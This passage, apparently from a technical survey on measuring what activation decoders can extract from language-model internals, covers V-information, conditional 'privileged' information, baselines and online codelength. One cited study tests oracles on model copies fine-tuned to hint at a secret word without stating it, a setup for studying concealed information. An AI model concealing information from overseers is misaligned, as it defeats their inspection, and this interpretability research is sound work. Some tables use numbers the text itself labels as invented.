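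The format of the answer limits how much information the measurement can find. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, however much information the activation contains. A free description can carry far more, but it also includes more wording that the two models can predict unequally well. Even small conventions, such as whether reference answers end with a full stop, affect the result, because a model that has not learned them has a higher loss on every example.

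### What a high loss can mean

A decoder can have a high loss because the answer was never determined by the target model's input, because the activation lost something that the input contained, or because the decoder predicted badly. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, separate these causes. They studied encoders that turn text with spelling errors into vectors, from which another model has to recover the clean text. With $X$ for the target model's input, their result becomes

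$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Y\mid R)] = H(Y\mid X)+I(Y;X\mid R)+\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)\right]$$

The entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ is the ambiguity of the input, including the annotator's free choice of wording. The conditional mutual information $I(Y;X\mid R)$ is the information about the answer that is in the input but was lost in the representation. The divergence measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true ones. Santoso and colleagues further divide this mismatch into the part that even the best decoder of a given class could not avoid and the part that comes from imperfect training.

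None of the three terms can be negative, so a low loss proves that the representation has lost little information, though a high loss by itself proves nothing about the representation. Santoso and colleagues give an example with two independent random bits, stored in each other's positions. A readout that predicts each bit from its own position does no better than chance and has a total loss of two bits. A readout that sees both positions can swap them and reach zero loss. The vectors hold the same information in both cases, so the whole difference in loss is mismatch. A low loss on only the first few tokens of a text is evidence about those tokens and not about the rest.

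The formula assumes that the activation contains no information about the answer beyond what the input supplies. This is true when a single fixed model computes the activation from the text, but not when researchers compare several models that have each learned a different secret, unless $X$ also specifies which model produced the activation. Santoso and colleagues also exclude readouts that see earlier tokens of the correct text, as a decoder does during scoring. Their formula still applies to the decoder's total loss, because the product of its token probabilities is a probability distribution over whole texts given the activation. It does not apply to individual tokens, because earlier tokens also help predict later ones.

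Different prompts almost never produce the same last-token activation, so the lost-information term should be close to zero for many language models. Anything a decoder misses beyond the input's own ambiguity then counts as mismatch, even if no practical decoder could recover it.

Santoso and colleagues' experiments illustrate how hard it is to tell whether a vector has lost information or holds it in a form that the test cannot use. They trained the same architecture with two recipes, one that rewarded agreement between vectors for related texts and one that also required the vectors to predict the clean text. A common measure of the vectors' spread gave almost the same value for both. But when they searched for the clean text that matched a corrupted one, the right text came first 13.5 percent of the time with the agreement recipe and 98.8 percent with the other. The test measured what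 one search method could find, so it did not establish whether the agreement recipe had discarded the content or stored it in a form that the search could not use.

### Candidate lists and free answers

If a researcher can list the possible answers in advance, the decoder can score each one, and dividing by their total probability gives

$$q_S(y\mid h)=\frac{q(y\mid h)}{\sum_{y'\in S}q(y'\mid h)}$$

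where $S$ is the list and $h$ the activation. This restores the advantage of labels. If there are 20 candidates and all are equally common, their entropy is exactly $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits. No baseline model is necessary, and 4.32 minus the decoder's loss is once again a lower bound on mutual information. But it is a bound on what the activation reveals about the choice among these 20 answers, which is a narrower question.

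The list also helps the decoder. Suppose that, in free text, the decoder gives "moon" a probability of 0.02 and the other 19 candidates a combined 0.02. Restricting the answer to the list raises the probability of "moon" to one half, so encoding it takes one bit instead of 5.64. The other 4.64 bits specify that the answer is on the list. Woodrow and Piech point out that such scores always overestimate the free-text probability when some probability lies outside the list. They added an "other" option to their prompts, which gave the best estimates of the conditional probability on all three datasets.

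Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, compared free answers with a candidate list on four activation oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They tested each oracle on 20 copies of a target model, each fine-tuned to hint at one secret word without writing it. They gave each copy 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", and passed the activations from the last ten tokens to the oracle with each of three questions about the secret, which gave 6,000 samples per method and oracle.

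They tested five ways to score confidence in an answer: the probability of the answer word in free text, the agreement among 20 sampled answers, a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote, the probability it gave to the label "very high" when asked about its confidence, and its probability for the best of the 20 candidate words. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the last column shows how often a correct answer got higher confidence than an incorrect one.

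| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Correct ranked higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the free answer | 21.7–43.3 | 3.7–25.5 | 66.6–90.5 |
| Agreement of 20 samples (temperature 1) | 21.9–42.9 | 5.7–17.7 | 72.4–88.7 |
| Written number | 21.7–43.3 | 56.2–78.3 | 40.4–53.1 |
| Probability of "very high" | 21.7–43.3 | 6.9–42.5 | 63.5–81.3 |
| Best of 20 candidates | 53.3–64.6 | 7.8–13.1 | 92.2–95.9 |

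When the oracles answered in free text, at least 98 percent of their wrong answers named none of the 20 words on the list. They wrote "secret", "password" or "yes" instead, or nothing at all. On those same samples, choosing from the list found the right word in 32 to 48 percent of cases, compared with the 5 percent expected from guessing without activations. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to competition between strings. Generic words take up probability that the secret word would otherwise receive, so the loss on the secret word in free text can be high even when the oracle has extracted information about it.

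The confidence numbers that the oracles wrote were useless as probabilities. One oracle wrote "100" on essentially every sample, although it was right on fewer than a quarter of them, and a single wrong answer given a probability of one would make the codelength infinite. The oracles' actual token probabilities can serve as a code even when they are badly calibrated, because any set of probabilities that adds up to one defines a valid code. Poor calibration makes the code longer, and the extra length counts as part of the decoder's mismatch. Rescaling the probabilities on separate data can shorten the code without extracting anything new from the activations, so a fair comparison would rescale the baseline as well.

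A calibration correction may not carry over to new answers. Torrielli and colleagues tested one standard correction on free-text probabilities from the oracle built on Qwen3-8B. When they fitted and tested it on random halves of the data, the calibration error fell from 25.8 to 1.8 points. When they fitted it on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten, the error fell only from 17.2 to 12.8 points.

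The study also reports a negative log-likelihood for every method, but this measures how well the confidence predicts whether the oracle's answer is right, not the codelength of the secret word. With the candidate list, it was 0.324 nats (0.47 bits) on the same oracle. Encoding the word itself takes at least as many bits, because when the oracle chooses the wrong word, the right one can have no more than the remaining probability. So the oracle saved at most 3.85 of the 4.32 bits. The actual saving depends on the probability it gave the right word when it chose another, and the study does not report those probabilities.

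## Usable information relative to a chosen class of decoders

Mutual information includes information that no practical decoder could recover from an activation. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead fix in advance the set of predictors that an observer may use, and count only the information that the best predictors in that set can exploit.

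### V-entropy, V-information and the null input

Xu and colleagues call the set a *predictive family* and write it $V$. Each member $f$ receives either an activation $r$ or a null input $\varnothing$, which stands for having no activation, and returns a probability for every possible text. The *V-entropies* are the lowest average log losses that members of the family can reach or approach, without the activation and with it:

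$$H_V(Y)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right]$$

$$H_V(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right]$$

*V-information* is the difference:

$$I_V(R\to Y)=H_V(Y)-H_V(Y\mid R)$$

If $V$ contains every function, these quantities equal the ordinary entropies and mutual information. Otherwise the direction of prediction matters. Predicting a text from an activation is a different task from predicting an activation from a text, and a natural language autoencoder uses a different model for each.

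*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates V-information by fine-tuning one copy of a model on inputs and answers and another on answers alone, with an empty string as the input, then comparing their losses on new data. This is similar to subtracting a decoder's loss from a baseline's, except that both models must come from the same family. If even the best baseline in the family has a loss above the true entropy, that gap is part of V-information, not a measurement error.

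The family must satisfy a condition called *optional ignorance*. If a member gives a distribution $P$ for at least one input, the family must also contain a member that gives $P$ for every input, including the null one. V-information then cannot be negative, because an observer who has the activation can still make the best prediction possible without it. Optional ignorance also guarantees that an activation independent of the text has zero V-information. A linear probe satisfies the condition because it can set its input weights to zero and keep only its bias.

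For a single activation and text, Ethayarajh and colleagues define *pointwise V-information*,

$$\mathrm{PVI}(r\to y)=-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y)+\log_2 g'[r](y)$$

where $g$ is the best member of the family without activations and $g'$ the best with them. In the moon example, where the text costs 17 bits without the activation and 10 with it, the pointwise value would be 7 bits if both predictors were the best in their family. The average over all examples is the V-information. Single values can be negative, and some of the lowest values that Ethayarajh and colleagues found belonged to mislabelled sentences, so very negative values might help to find wrong reference texts too. An average over one part of the data, such as the questions about personas, is not the V-information of that part, because the predictors were fitted to the whole collection.

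### How computation creates usable information

Suppose an activation stores two independent random bits and the label records whether they differ. A linear probe can only guess the label, so the V-information for the linear family is zero. If the next layer computes the answer and stores it as a third number, a linear probe can read it, and the V-information is one bit. The mutual information is one bit at both layers. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which also makes a label easier to predict without adding mutual information. The data-processing inequality therefore does not hold for V-information, which gives "ease of extraction" the rigorous definition that Pimentel's group had asked for.

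Hewitt and colleagues measured the effect in RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, with linear probes that predicted a sentence's sentiment from the average of its vectors. V-entropy was 0.643 bits at the embedding layer, 0.462 at layer seven and 0.583 at layer twelve. Averaging word embeddings discards word order, which may explain some of the early drop. It does not explain the later rise, which suggests that the last layers made sentiment harder for a linear probe to extract.

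### Why a stronger decoder can give a lower value

A probe that outputs labels can match their overall frequencies with its bias term alone, so $H_V(Y)=H(Y)$ for nearly every family in use. Enlarging the family leaves this term unchanged and cannot increase the other term, $H_V(Y\mid R)$. V-information therefore stays the same or rises as the family grows, and it never exceeds the mutual information. Ethayarajh and colleagues state that a task is at least as easy for a larger family as for a smaller one, explicitly assuming that both can model the label distribution.

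Decoders that generate sentences do not meet that assumption. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) gives the example of English-to-French translation. Without the English sentence, the best predictor is a French language model, and larger language models predict French better. Similarly, a larger decoder will usually predict descriptions of activations better even when it receives no activation.

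| Decoder family (invented numbers) | V-entropy without activation | V-entropy with activation | V-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Large, containing the small one | 25 | 20 | 5 |

The large family predicts the texts better in both columns, but its V-information is only half as large. If $U$ is the large family and $V$ the small one, the change is

$$I_U-I_V=\left[H_V(Y\mid R)-H_U(Y\mid R)\right]-\left[H_V(Y)-H_U(Y)\right]=10-15=-5$$

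The large decoder is still the better choice for predicting the text from the activation, because its loss is 20 bits, compared with 30 for the small decoder.

A small example shows how the extra bits arise. Suppose an activation encodes one of 16 equally likely English nouns, and the reference text consists of the noun and its French translation, which is different for each noun. The noun determines the whole text, so the mutual information is 4 bits. A weak family that predicts the two words separately, and cannot use one to predict the other, needs 4 bits for each word without the activation and none with it. Its V-information is therefore 8 bits, which counts the noun's 4 bits twice. A stronger family that can translate needs only 4 bits in total without the activation, because the French word follows from the English one, and none with it, so its V-information is 4 bits.

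V-information can exceed mutual information by more than this. Suppose that there are two equally likely activations and that the target is a number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and mean 3 for one activation and −3 for the other. Let the family contain only Gaussians with variance 1, with any mean. Given the activation, the best mean is 3 or −3 and the average squared error is 1. Without it, the best single mean is 0 and the average squared error is $1+3^2=10$. The log loss of such a Gaussian, in nats, is half the squared error plus a constant, so

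$$I_V=\frac{10-1}{2}=4.5\text{ nats}$$

The mutual information is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, the entropy of a choice between two activations. The family has such a high loss without the activation because it cannot represent a distribution with two peaks. Xu and colleagues show that for linear predictors with a fixed variance of one half, V-information equals the variance that linear regression explains, which is 9 here. With a variance of 1, V-information is half that, or 4.5 nats.

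In terms of divergences, the relation is the same as for the estimator based on two losses:

$$I_V(R\to Y)=I(Y;R)+D_0-D_1$$

where $D_0$ and $D_1$ are now the gaps that remain for the family's best predictors without and with the activation. V-information exceeds mutual information whenever $D_0$ is larger than $D_1$, and perfect training does not prevent that.

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) extended V-information software from single labels to whole output sequences, using the average log-probability per token. The paper states that usable information is less than mutual information because the decoder families are limited in size. This is correct for labels, but the noun example is a counterexample for texts. Researchers who compare decoders on text should therefore publish both V-entropies, since the difference alone does not show which one changed.

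### Conditional V-information and a definition of privileged information

Ordinary V-information does not separate what the activation adds from what the target model's input text already provides. Hewitt and colleagues introduced *conditional V-information* for such comparisons. With the input text $X$ as the baseline, it is

$$I_V(R\to Y\mid X)=H_V(Y\mid X)-H_V(Y\mid X,R)$$

One decoder receives only the input text, and the other receives both the input text and the activation. This differs from comparing a decoder that receives only the input text with one that receives only the activation. Suppose the reference text states the topic of a request and whether the target model will refuse it. Decoders can easily read the topic from the input text and the refusal from the activation.

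| What the decoder receives (invented numbers) | V-entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| Activation only | 15 |
| Input text only | 12 |
| Input text and activation | 9 |

Adding the activation to the text saves 3 bits, so the activation provides something that the decoder could not get from the text, even though the activation alone is 3 bits worse than the text alone.

Hewitt and colleagues used this method to test whether ELMo's first layer represents part of speech better than its second or only makes the word easier to identify, a question the selectivity experiments had left open. When each probe received only its layer, the first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information than the word embedding, and the second had 0.16 bits more. When both probes also received the embedding, the values were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the difference between the layers therefore came from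 information that the embedding already contained.

The Shannon version of the conditional quantity is useless for a decoder. A fixed target model computes the activation from its input, $R=\phi(X)$, so an observer who has $X$ and unlimited computation gains nothing from $R$:

$$I(Y;R\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,\phi(X))=0$$

For a fixed target model, privileged information can exist only because decoders have limited computation. An activation $R$ contains privileged information about $Y$, relative to a decoder family $V$, if $I_V(R\to Y\mid X)>0$.

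This definition applies Hewitt's quantity to an idea that Li and colleagues describe informally, and neither paper states it in this form. Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. Their criterion is stricter than this definition, because someone who can prompt the target model also sees its answers. The baseline would have to include the target model's outputs as well as its input to match their criterion.

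The result of zero assumes a single fixed target model. In the secret-word test by Torrielli and colleagues, the prompt does not indicate which of the 20 copies received it, so even the Shannon quantity can be as large as 4.32 bits. It returns to zero if the baseline also identifies the copy.

The amount of privileged information also depends on how closely the decoder resembles the target model. Bersia and Gaintseva, like Karvonen's group, make their oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the target model with LoRA. They give it activations from layer 18. If such an oracle received the input text instead, its own layers could repeat much of the target model's computation, so the activation would mainly save it 18 layers of computation. A smaller decoder with different training might gain far more from the same activation. At the other extreme, a decoder family that could run the target model and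 read the result would gain nothing from the activation. A conditional value of zero therefore means that these decoders do not need the activation, which may still contain information.

### Choosing the family

Hewitt and colleagues advise choosing the decoder family for reasons outside the theory, as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property. When the decoders are pretrained, choosing the family mainly means deciding what training may change.

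| Family | What varies between members | Can a member ignore the activation? |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen decoder | Nothing | Usually not |
| Trained prompt | The prompt's vectors | No guarantee |
| LoRA of fixed rank | Low-rank additions to one set of pretrained weights | No guarantee |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights of one architecture | Yes |

A single frozen decoder takes the least compute to test. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, estimated pointwise values for text classification without fine-tuning. They gave a frozen language model a prompt with a few solved examples, and then the same prompt with all inputs left blank. As expected, the values were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. But a frozen model cannot be trained to ignore its input, and some of the results are impossible for true V-information, which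 is never negative. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, GPT-3 was right 72 percent of the time and averaged 1.16 bits for correct answers and −7.68 for wrong ones, which gives an overall average of about −1.3 bits.

The blank prompt was also a poor baseline. On a task with three labels, encoding the answer with a uniform guess takes 1.58 bits, so no predictor can save more than that. GPT-3's correct answers saved an average of 2.57 bits compared with the blank prompt, which must therefore have given those answers less probability than a uniform guess would. Lu and colleagues consider the values stable because different sets of solved examples gave similar averages. The values for individual inputs were less consistent, as the correlation between sets had a median of 0.71 but was below 0.3 in 23 percent of cases.

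*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) analyzes what a model gains from information in its context and explains both problems. Chlon and Huang derive the same three-term formula as above for a frozen model, and conclude that a context with no relevant information can still save up to $D_0$ bits by correcting the model's prior expectations, for example about the format of the answer. Irrelevant context can also make predictions worse. In a frozen network that predicts the shape of objects, adding eight patches of points that missed the relevant feature raised the code length from 4.99 to 9.06 bits per location. A patched activation could have either effect on an ordinary language model.

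Training a prompt or a LoRA reduces these problems but does not rule them out. Hewitt and colleagues give a counterexample to optional ignorance in which a network's random, frozen first layer mixes two inputs, so the later layers may be unable to ignore one of them. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that most neural models meet the condition if fine-tuned with no frozen parameters, but both LoRA and trained prompts keep the original weights frozen.

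The definition suggests a repair, which is to add, for every decoder in the family and every possible activation $r_0$, a predictor that always receives $r_0$ in place of the real activation. This is not an established procedure for decoders. The enlarged family satisfies optional ignorance, and its V-entropy without the activation is the lowest loss that any of its decoders can reach with a constant input. If the real activations only make the predictions worse, the best predictor uses the constant, and the V-information is zero instead of negative.

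A frozen decoder is equivalent to a LoRA whose weight updates are all zero, and full fine-tuning can reproduce any LoRA. Moving from a frozen decoder to LoRA, and then to full fine-tuning, therefore never raises either V-entropy, but it can raise or lower V-information. A measured value means little unless the researcher also reports the base model and the LoRA's rank.

Under full fine-tuning, the decoder family contains every setting of the weights, so V-information does not depend on the starting point. A pretrained decoder and a randomly initialized one with the same architecture have exactly the same V-information, although the pretrained one will predict far better with any realistic amount of training data. As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, V-information ignores how many examples it takes to find the best predictor. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure that limits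 running time instead of architecture. It uses the program that minimizes the length of the program plus the length of the data encoded with it, so a longer predictor adds to the total. The program's length measures structure, and the encoded data's length measures randomness.

### What the estimation guarantee requires

Xu and colleagues prove that V-information can be estimated from $N$ samples with a known margin of error. With probability at least $1-2\delta$,

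$$\left|I_V-\hat I_V\right|\le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

The theorem assumes that every log-probability lies between $-B$ and $B$. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family's log-probabilities can fit random plus and minus signs attached to the samples. The estimate $\hat I_V$ uses the predictors in the family that fit the samples best.

If each reference text has 20 tokens and a decoder gives every token a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, encoding a text takes at most 400 bits, so $B=400$. With 16,732 examples, the size of the *LatentQA* training set, and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is 15 bits. With a million examples it is 2 bits, which might be acceptable.

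The first term is the main obstacle. If the family is flexible enough to memorize its training texts, it can give probability near one to all the texts with a plus sign and the minimum probability to the others. The complexity is then about $B/2$, or 200 bits, and the first term is 800 bits. The V-information cannot exceed 400 bits here, so the guarantee is true but uninformative. More data helps only once there is more than the family can memorize. For a single frozen decoder, the complexity is zero and the guarantee is meaningful, but that family is the most likely to violate optional ignorance.

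The theorem also assumes that training finds the best predictor in the family. Frey and Ethayarajh, who fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to estimate V-information about a shopping agent's decisions, note that nothing guarantees this for large language models. Even if training doesn't find the best predictor, a trained decoder's average loss on enough new examples is approximately an upper bound on the V-entropy, whatever the size of the family. But the difference between two such losses is not a bound on the V-information.

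Researchers can check whether the estimate stops changing as they add training data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained BERT on growing fractions of a dataset of sentence pairs, 80 percent of the data gave the same average estimate as all of it. Such a plateau is evidence that more data of the same kind would not help, but a different optimizer or starting point might still lead to a better predictor. The estimate was also highly sensitive to overfitting. After ten passes through the data, it had fallen to its lowest point for all four models they compared, while accuracy had declined only slightly. A decoder that became overconfident in the same way would make the activations appear to contain less information.

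### Null, shuffled and mean activations

In theory, any constant can serve as the null input, provided that the predictor is trained with it and the family satisfies optional ignorance. Hewitt and colleagues make this point and use a vector of zeros. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which scores written rationales, describes masking with constants as common practice. The choice of constant matters when researchers avoid a separate training run by taking a decoder trained on real activations and changing its input only at test time.

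A vector of zeros does not work with the most common kind of activation oracle, because Karvonen's formula divides the activation by its norm, which is zero for this vector. The program has to skip the addition, which leaves the placeholder in a state that did not occur in the decoder's training, so the baseline may be poor.

The mean of many activations avoids the division by zero, and rescaling gives it the usual length. But it may point in a direction unlike that of any real activation, so the decoder's response to it is still hard to interpret. The average also has to cover the whole training set, because averaging only the activations from the copy of a model that hides the word "moon" could reveal the word.

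A shuffled activation, taken from another example, looks normal to the decoder but is misleading. Suppose that two answers are equally likely, that the activation points to the right one 90 percent of the time, and that the decoder correctly gives that answer a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is 0.47 bits. Predicting without the activation costs 1 bit, so the information is 0.53 bits. With shuffled activations the decoder is just as confident but right only half of the time, and its loss is 1.74 bits. Subtracting the real loss from this one gives 1.27 bits, more than the answer's entire entropy. Even for a perfect decoder, the loss on shuffled activations exceeds the entropy of the text by

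$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(R)\,p(Y)\,\Vert\,p(R,Y)\right)$$

which is 0.74 bits here and has no upper limit in general.

Shuffling works much better if a second decoder is trained on the shuffled pairs from the start. This decoder learns to ignore the activations, but its inputs have the same format and typical size as the first decoder's. For conditional V-information, the input text stays paired with its own reference text, and only the activation comes from another example. If a decoder trained on shuffled activations and one trained on a constant reach the same loss, the choice between them did not affect the result.

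When the decoder receives activations from several positions, replacing one of them may not remove its information, because the target model may have copied that information to later positions. Chlon and Huang make the same point about deleting part of a language model's context, and require the model to recompute everything after the deletion. A researcher can replace all the activations to measure what they contribute together. Measuring the contribution of one passage in the input requires deleting the passage and running the target model again.

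## Online codelength for a pretrained decoder

V-information ignores how many examples a decoder needs for training, so two layers of a target model can have the same V-information even if a decoder needs fifty examples to learn to read one and fifty thousand to learn to read the other. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov measure this difference by counting the bits needed to send all the labels in a dataset to someone who has the activations but no trained probe.

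### Sending labels in blocks

Alice has $n$ activations with their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice could send the labels in fewer bits if Bob had a trained probe, but sending the probe's weights would also take bits. The *online code*, or prequential code, avoids sending the weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, the random seed, the training procedure and a series of points $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ that divide the data into blocks.

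Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels with a uniform code, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits for each label if there are $K$ possible ones. Both of them then train a probe on these labels. They use the same seed and procedure, so they end up with identical weights. Alice encodes the next block with this probe's probabilities, Bob decodes it, both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

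$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. In practice nobody sends anything. Researchers train the probes and add up their losses. Each probe predicts only labels that were absent from its training data, so memorizing a label does not make that label cheaper. A probe that predicts well after a few examples gives a short code, and one that reaches the same accuracy slowly gives a long one.

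### Differences that accuracy missed

Voita and Titov tried this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, which has 950,028 training words, and on the matching control task. Their probe was a perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which has low selectivity. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task (%) | Accuracy, control task (%) | Codelength, real task (kbits) | Codelength, control task (kbits) |
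|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was 75 percent longer. Much of this discrepancy arises because the control task gives each distinct word an independent random tag, so any code must use the full entropy of a tag the first time a word appears. Test accuracy doesn't reflect this added length, because the probe has memorized the tags by the time it is tested.

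The result did not depend on the choice of probe. Across ten probe settings on layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control task in eight, while codelength was shorter for real grammar in all ten. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the random seed (97.48 against 97.31 percent with one seed, 97.38 against 97.48 with another), but their codelengths stayed well apart over five seeds. This stability is weaker evidence than the control-task result, because nobody knows which of the two layers should rank higher.

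Voita and Titov also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random matrices. Part-of-speech accuracy on layer 1 fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, but the codelength rose from 192 to 294 kbits.

### The variational code and the cost of an adapter

Their other method, the *variational code*, sends the weights explicitly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and training finds a distribution $\beta$ that is broad for any weight whose exact value hardly matters. The length is

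$$L_{\text{var}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha)+\bar{L}_\beta$$

where $\bar{L}_\beta$ is the total log loss of the labels, averaged over weights drawn from $\beta$. The divergence is the price of the weights, and a weight that keeps its prior distribution costs nothing. The two codes gave similar results on ELMo. Variational training also removed unnecessary units, which left between 33 and 75 in each hidden layer for real tags and between 137 and 481 for random ones.

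For a decoder fine-tuned with LoRA, a natural prior would be centered on zero, where the decoder is unchanged. The divergence would then be the number of bits needed to describe what fine-tuning did. Applying the published formula to decoders in this way is an extrapolation.

In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed LoRA weights trained on ordinary fine-tuning tasks to a file, loaded the file back into the frozen model, and looked for the smallest file that kept 90 percent of the improvement in held-out loss. On a set of math problems, rounding every weight uniformly to about one bit kept 86 percent of the improvement. Another code of about the same size had a smaller numerical error but kept only 3 percent, because it deleted small but important weights. The numerical size of a change to the weights is therefore a poor guide to how many bits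 it needs.

Even at one bit per weight, sending the weights takes too many bits for a small dataset. A LoRA with ten million weights would take ten million bits, whereas the online code in the next example takes 3,300 bits for a hundred texts. By the end of the online code, Bob also has everything he needs to train the final decoder himself.

### The same protocol for sentences

There seems to be no published online codelength for a decoder that writes free text. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), a recent application of the online code, still uses a probe that outputs labels. The version given here for text combines published definitions, and all of its numbers are invented.

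Suppose each reference text has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072. A uniform code needs 17 bits per token, because $2^{17}=131{,}072$, and so 340 bits per text. Sending the first ten texts this way would take 3,400 bits. If Alice and Bob instead share a pretrained decoder, which already predicts English well and can read the question, they might need only about 60 bits per text before any training on activations.

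Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, define the protocol for classifiers so that the shared initial network encodes the first block. With blocks $B_1,\dots,B_K$, questions $c_i$, and $\theta_0$ for the pretrained decoder, the same definition for text is

$$L_{\text{online}}=\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\sum_{i\in B_{t+1}}-\log_2 q_{\theta_t}(y_i\mid h_i,c_i)$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after training on the first $t$ blocks. Alice and Bob both have the activations and the questions, but only Alice has the reference texts. They run the protocol once with true activations and once with shuffled ones, training a separate decoder on the mismatched pairs.

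| Block (invented numbers) | Texts | Bits per text, true activations | Bits per text, shuffled | Total, true | Total, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 62 | 600 | 620 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 60 | 25 | 44 | 1,500 | 2,640 |
| All | 100 | | | 3,300 | 4,760 |

The shuffled decoder's activations are useless, but it still improves from 62 to 44 bits because it learns how the annotators write and which answers are common. True activations save 1,460 bits in total, or 14.6 bits per text.

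Suppose both decoders then train on all 100 texts, and their losses on new texts are 22 and 43 bits. The gap is 21 bits per text, or 2,100 bits for 100 texts. The gap in codelength is 640 bits smaller because it includes the early texts, which the decoder had to predict before it had learned to use the activations. If another 900 texts followed at the final losses, the total codelengths would be 23,100 and 43,460 bits, a gap of 20.4 bits per text, so with enough data the online code gives nearly the same comparison as the final loss.

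With less data, online codelength and final loss can lead to different conclusions about two layers. If each text takes 60, 55 and 35 bits in the three blocks given activations from a second layer, the total is 4,350 bits, 1,050 more than for the first layer. The final loss might still be 22 for both, so comparing final losses would not show that the decoder needs more examples to learn to read the second layer.

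Voita and Titov also report compression, which is the uniform codelength divided by the actual one. This ratio is less useful for text because most of it comes from the decoder's knowledge of English. The uniform code for the hundred texts takes 34,000 bits, so the compression is 10.3 with true activations and 7.1 with shuffled ones.

The protocol extends to privileged information. If Alice and Bob also have the target model's input text in both runs, the difference in codelength measures how much the activations add to that text for a decoder that is still learning to use them.

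### Billions of parameters at no cost

Bob already has the decoder, so its parameters add nothing to the codelength. Sending an eight-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter would take 128 billion bits, far more than any realistic set of reference texts could save. Omitting these bits does not affect a comparison between true and shuffled activations, since both runs start from the same decoder. But the codelength then measures how much a decoder has to adapt, and large and small decoders that adapt equally well have equal codelengths.

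The researcher decides what Bob has at the start. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle, already trained on about a million examples, might need only 25 bits for each text from the first block on. The total would be about 2,500 bits, less than 3,300 only because the oracle learned to read activations before the counting began. If Bob starts with an ordinary language model, the total includes the bits needed for that learning. Starting with the oracle instead measures how many bits it takes to learn a new kind of question. Both are valid codes. A decoder already trained on these reference texts could encode them in almost no bits, so the researcher has to choose the decoder before seeing the texts and check that its training data do not include them.

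The standard answer to this kind of arbitrariness comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the length of the shortest program that produces some data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains that switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. With pretrained decoders, that constant can be as large as the description of a decoder, and a bound of 128 billion bits is too loose for comparing codes of a few thousand bits.

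The choice of decoder can change rankings as well as totals. David and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for the same three datasets on seven frozen models. The number of bits needed to keep the improvement differed substantially between models, and so did the order of the datasets. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) note in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a predictor's description length depends on the prior knowledge built into the learner. Neither group studied activation decoders, but their results suggest that a ranking of layers or questions by codelength should be repeated with a second family of decoders.

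A decoder's prior knowledge can also increase the number of bits that true activations save. If the decoder can recall Alice's country from her name, it saves bits on the country only when it gets the right name from the activation, so the difference in codelength includes those bits.

### Surplus and excess description length

The total of 3,300 bits combines the cost of learning with the cost of details that even the trained decoder cannot predict. To separate them, researchers subtract what the texts would have cost with a decoder that had nothing left to learn. *Surplus description length*, which Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the lowest loss $L^*$ that the model class can reach:

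$$\mathrm{SDL}=L_{\text{online}}-nL^*$$

Nobody knows $L^*$ for a large language model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace it with the final model's loss on new data:

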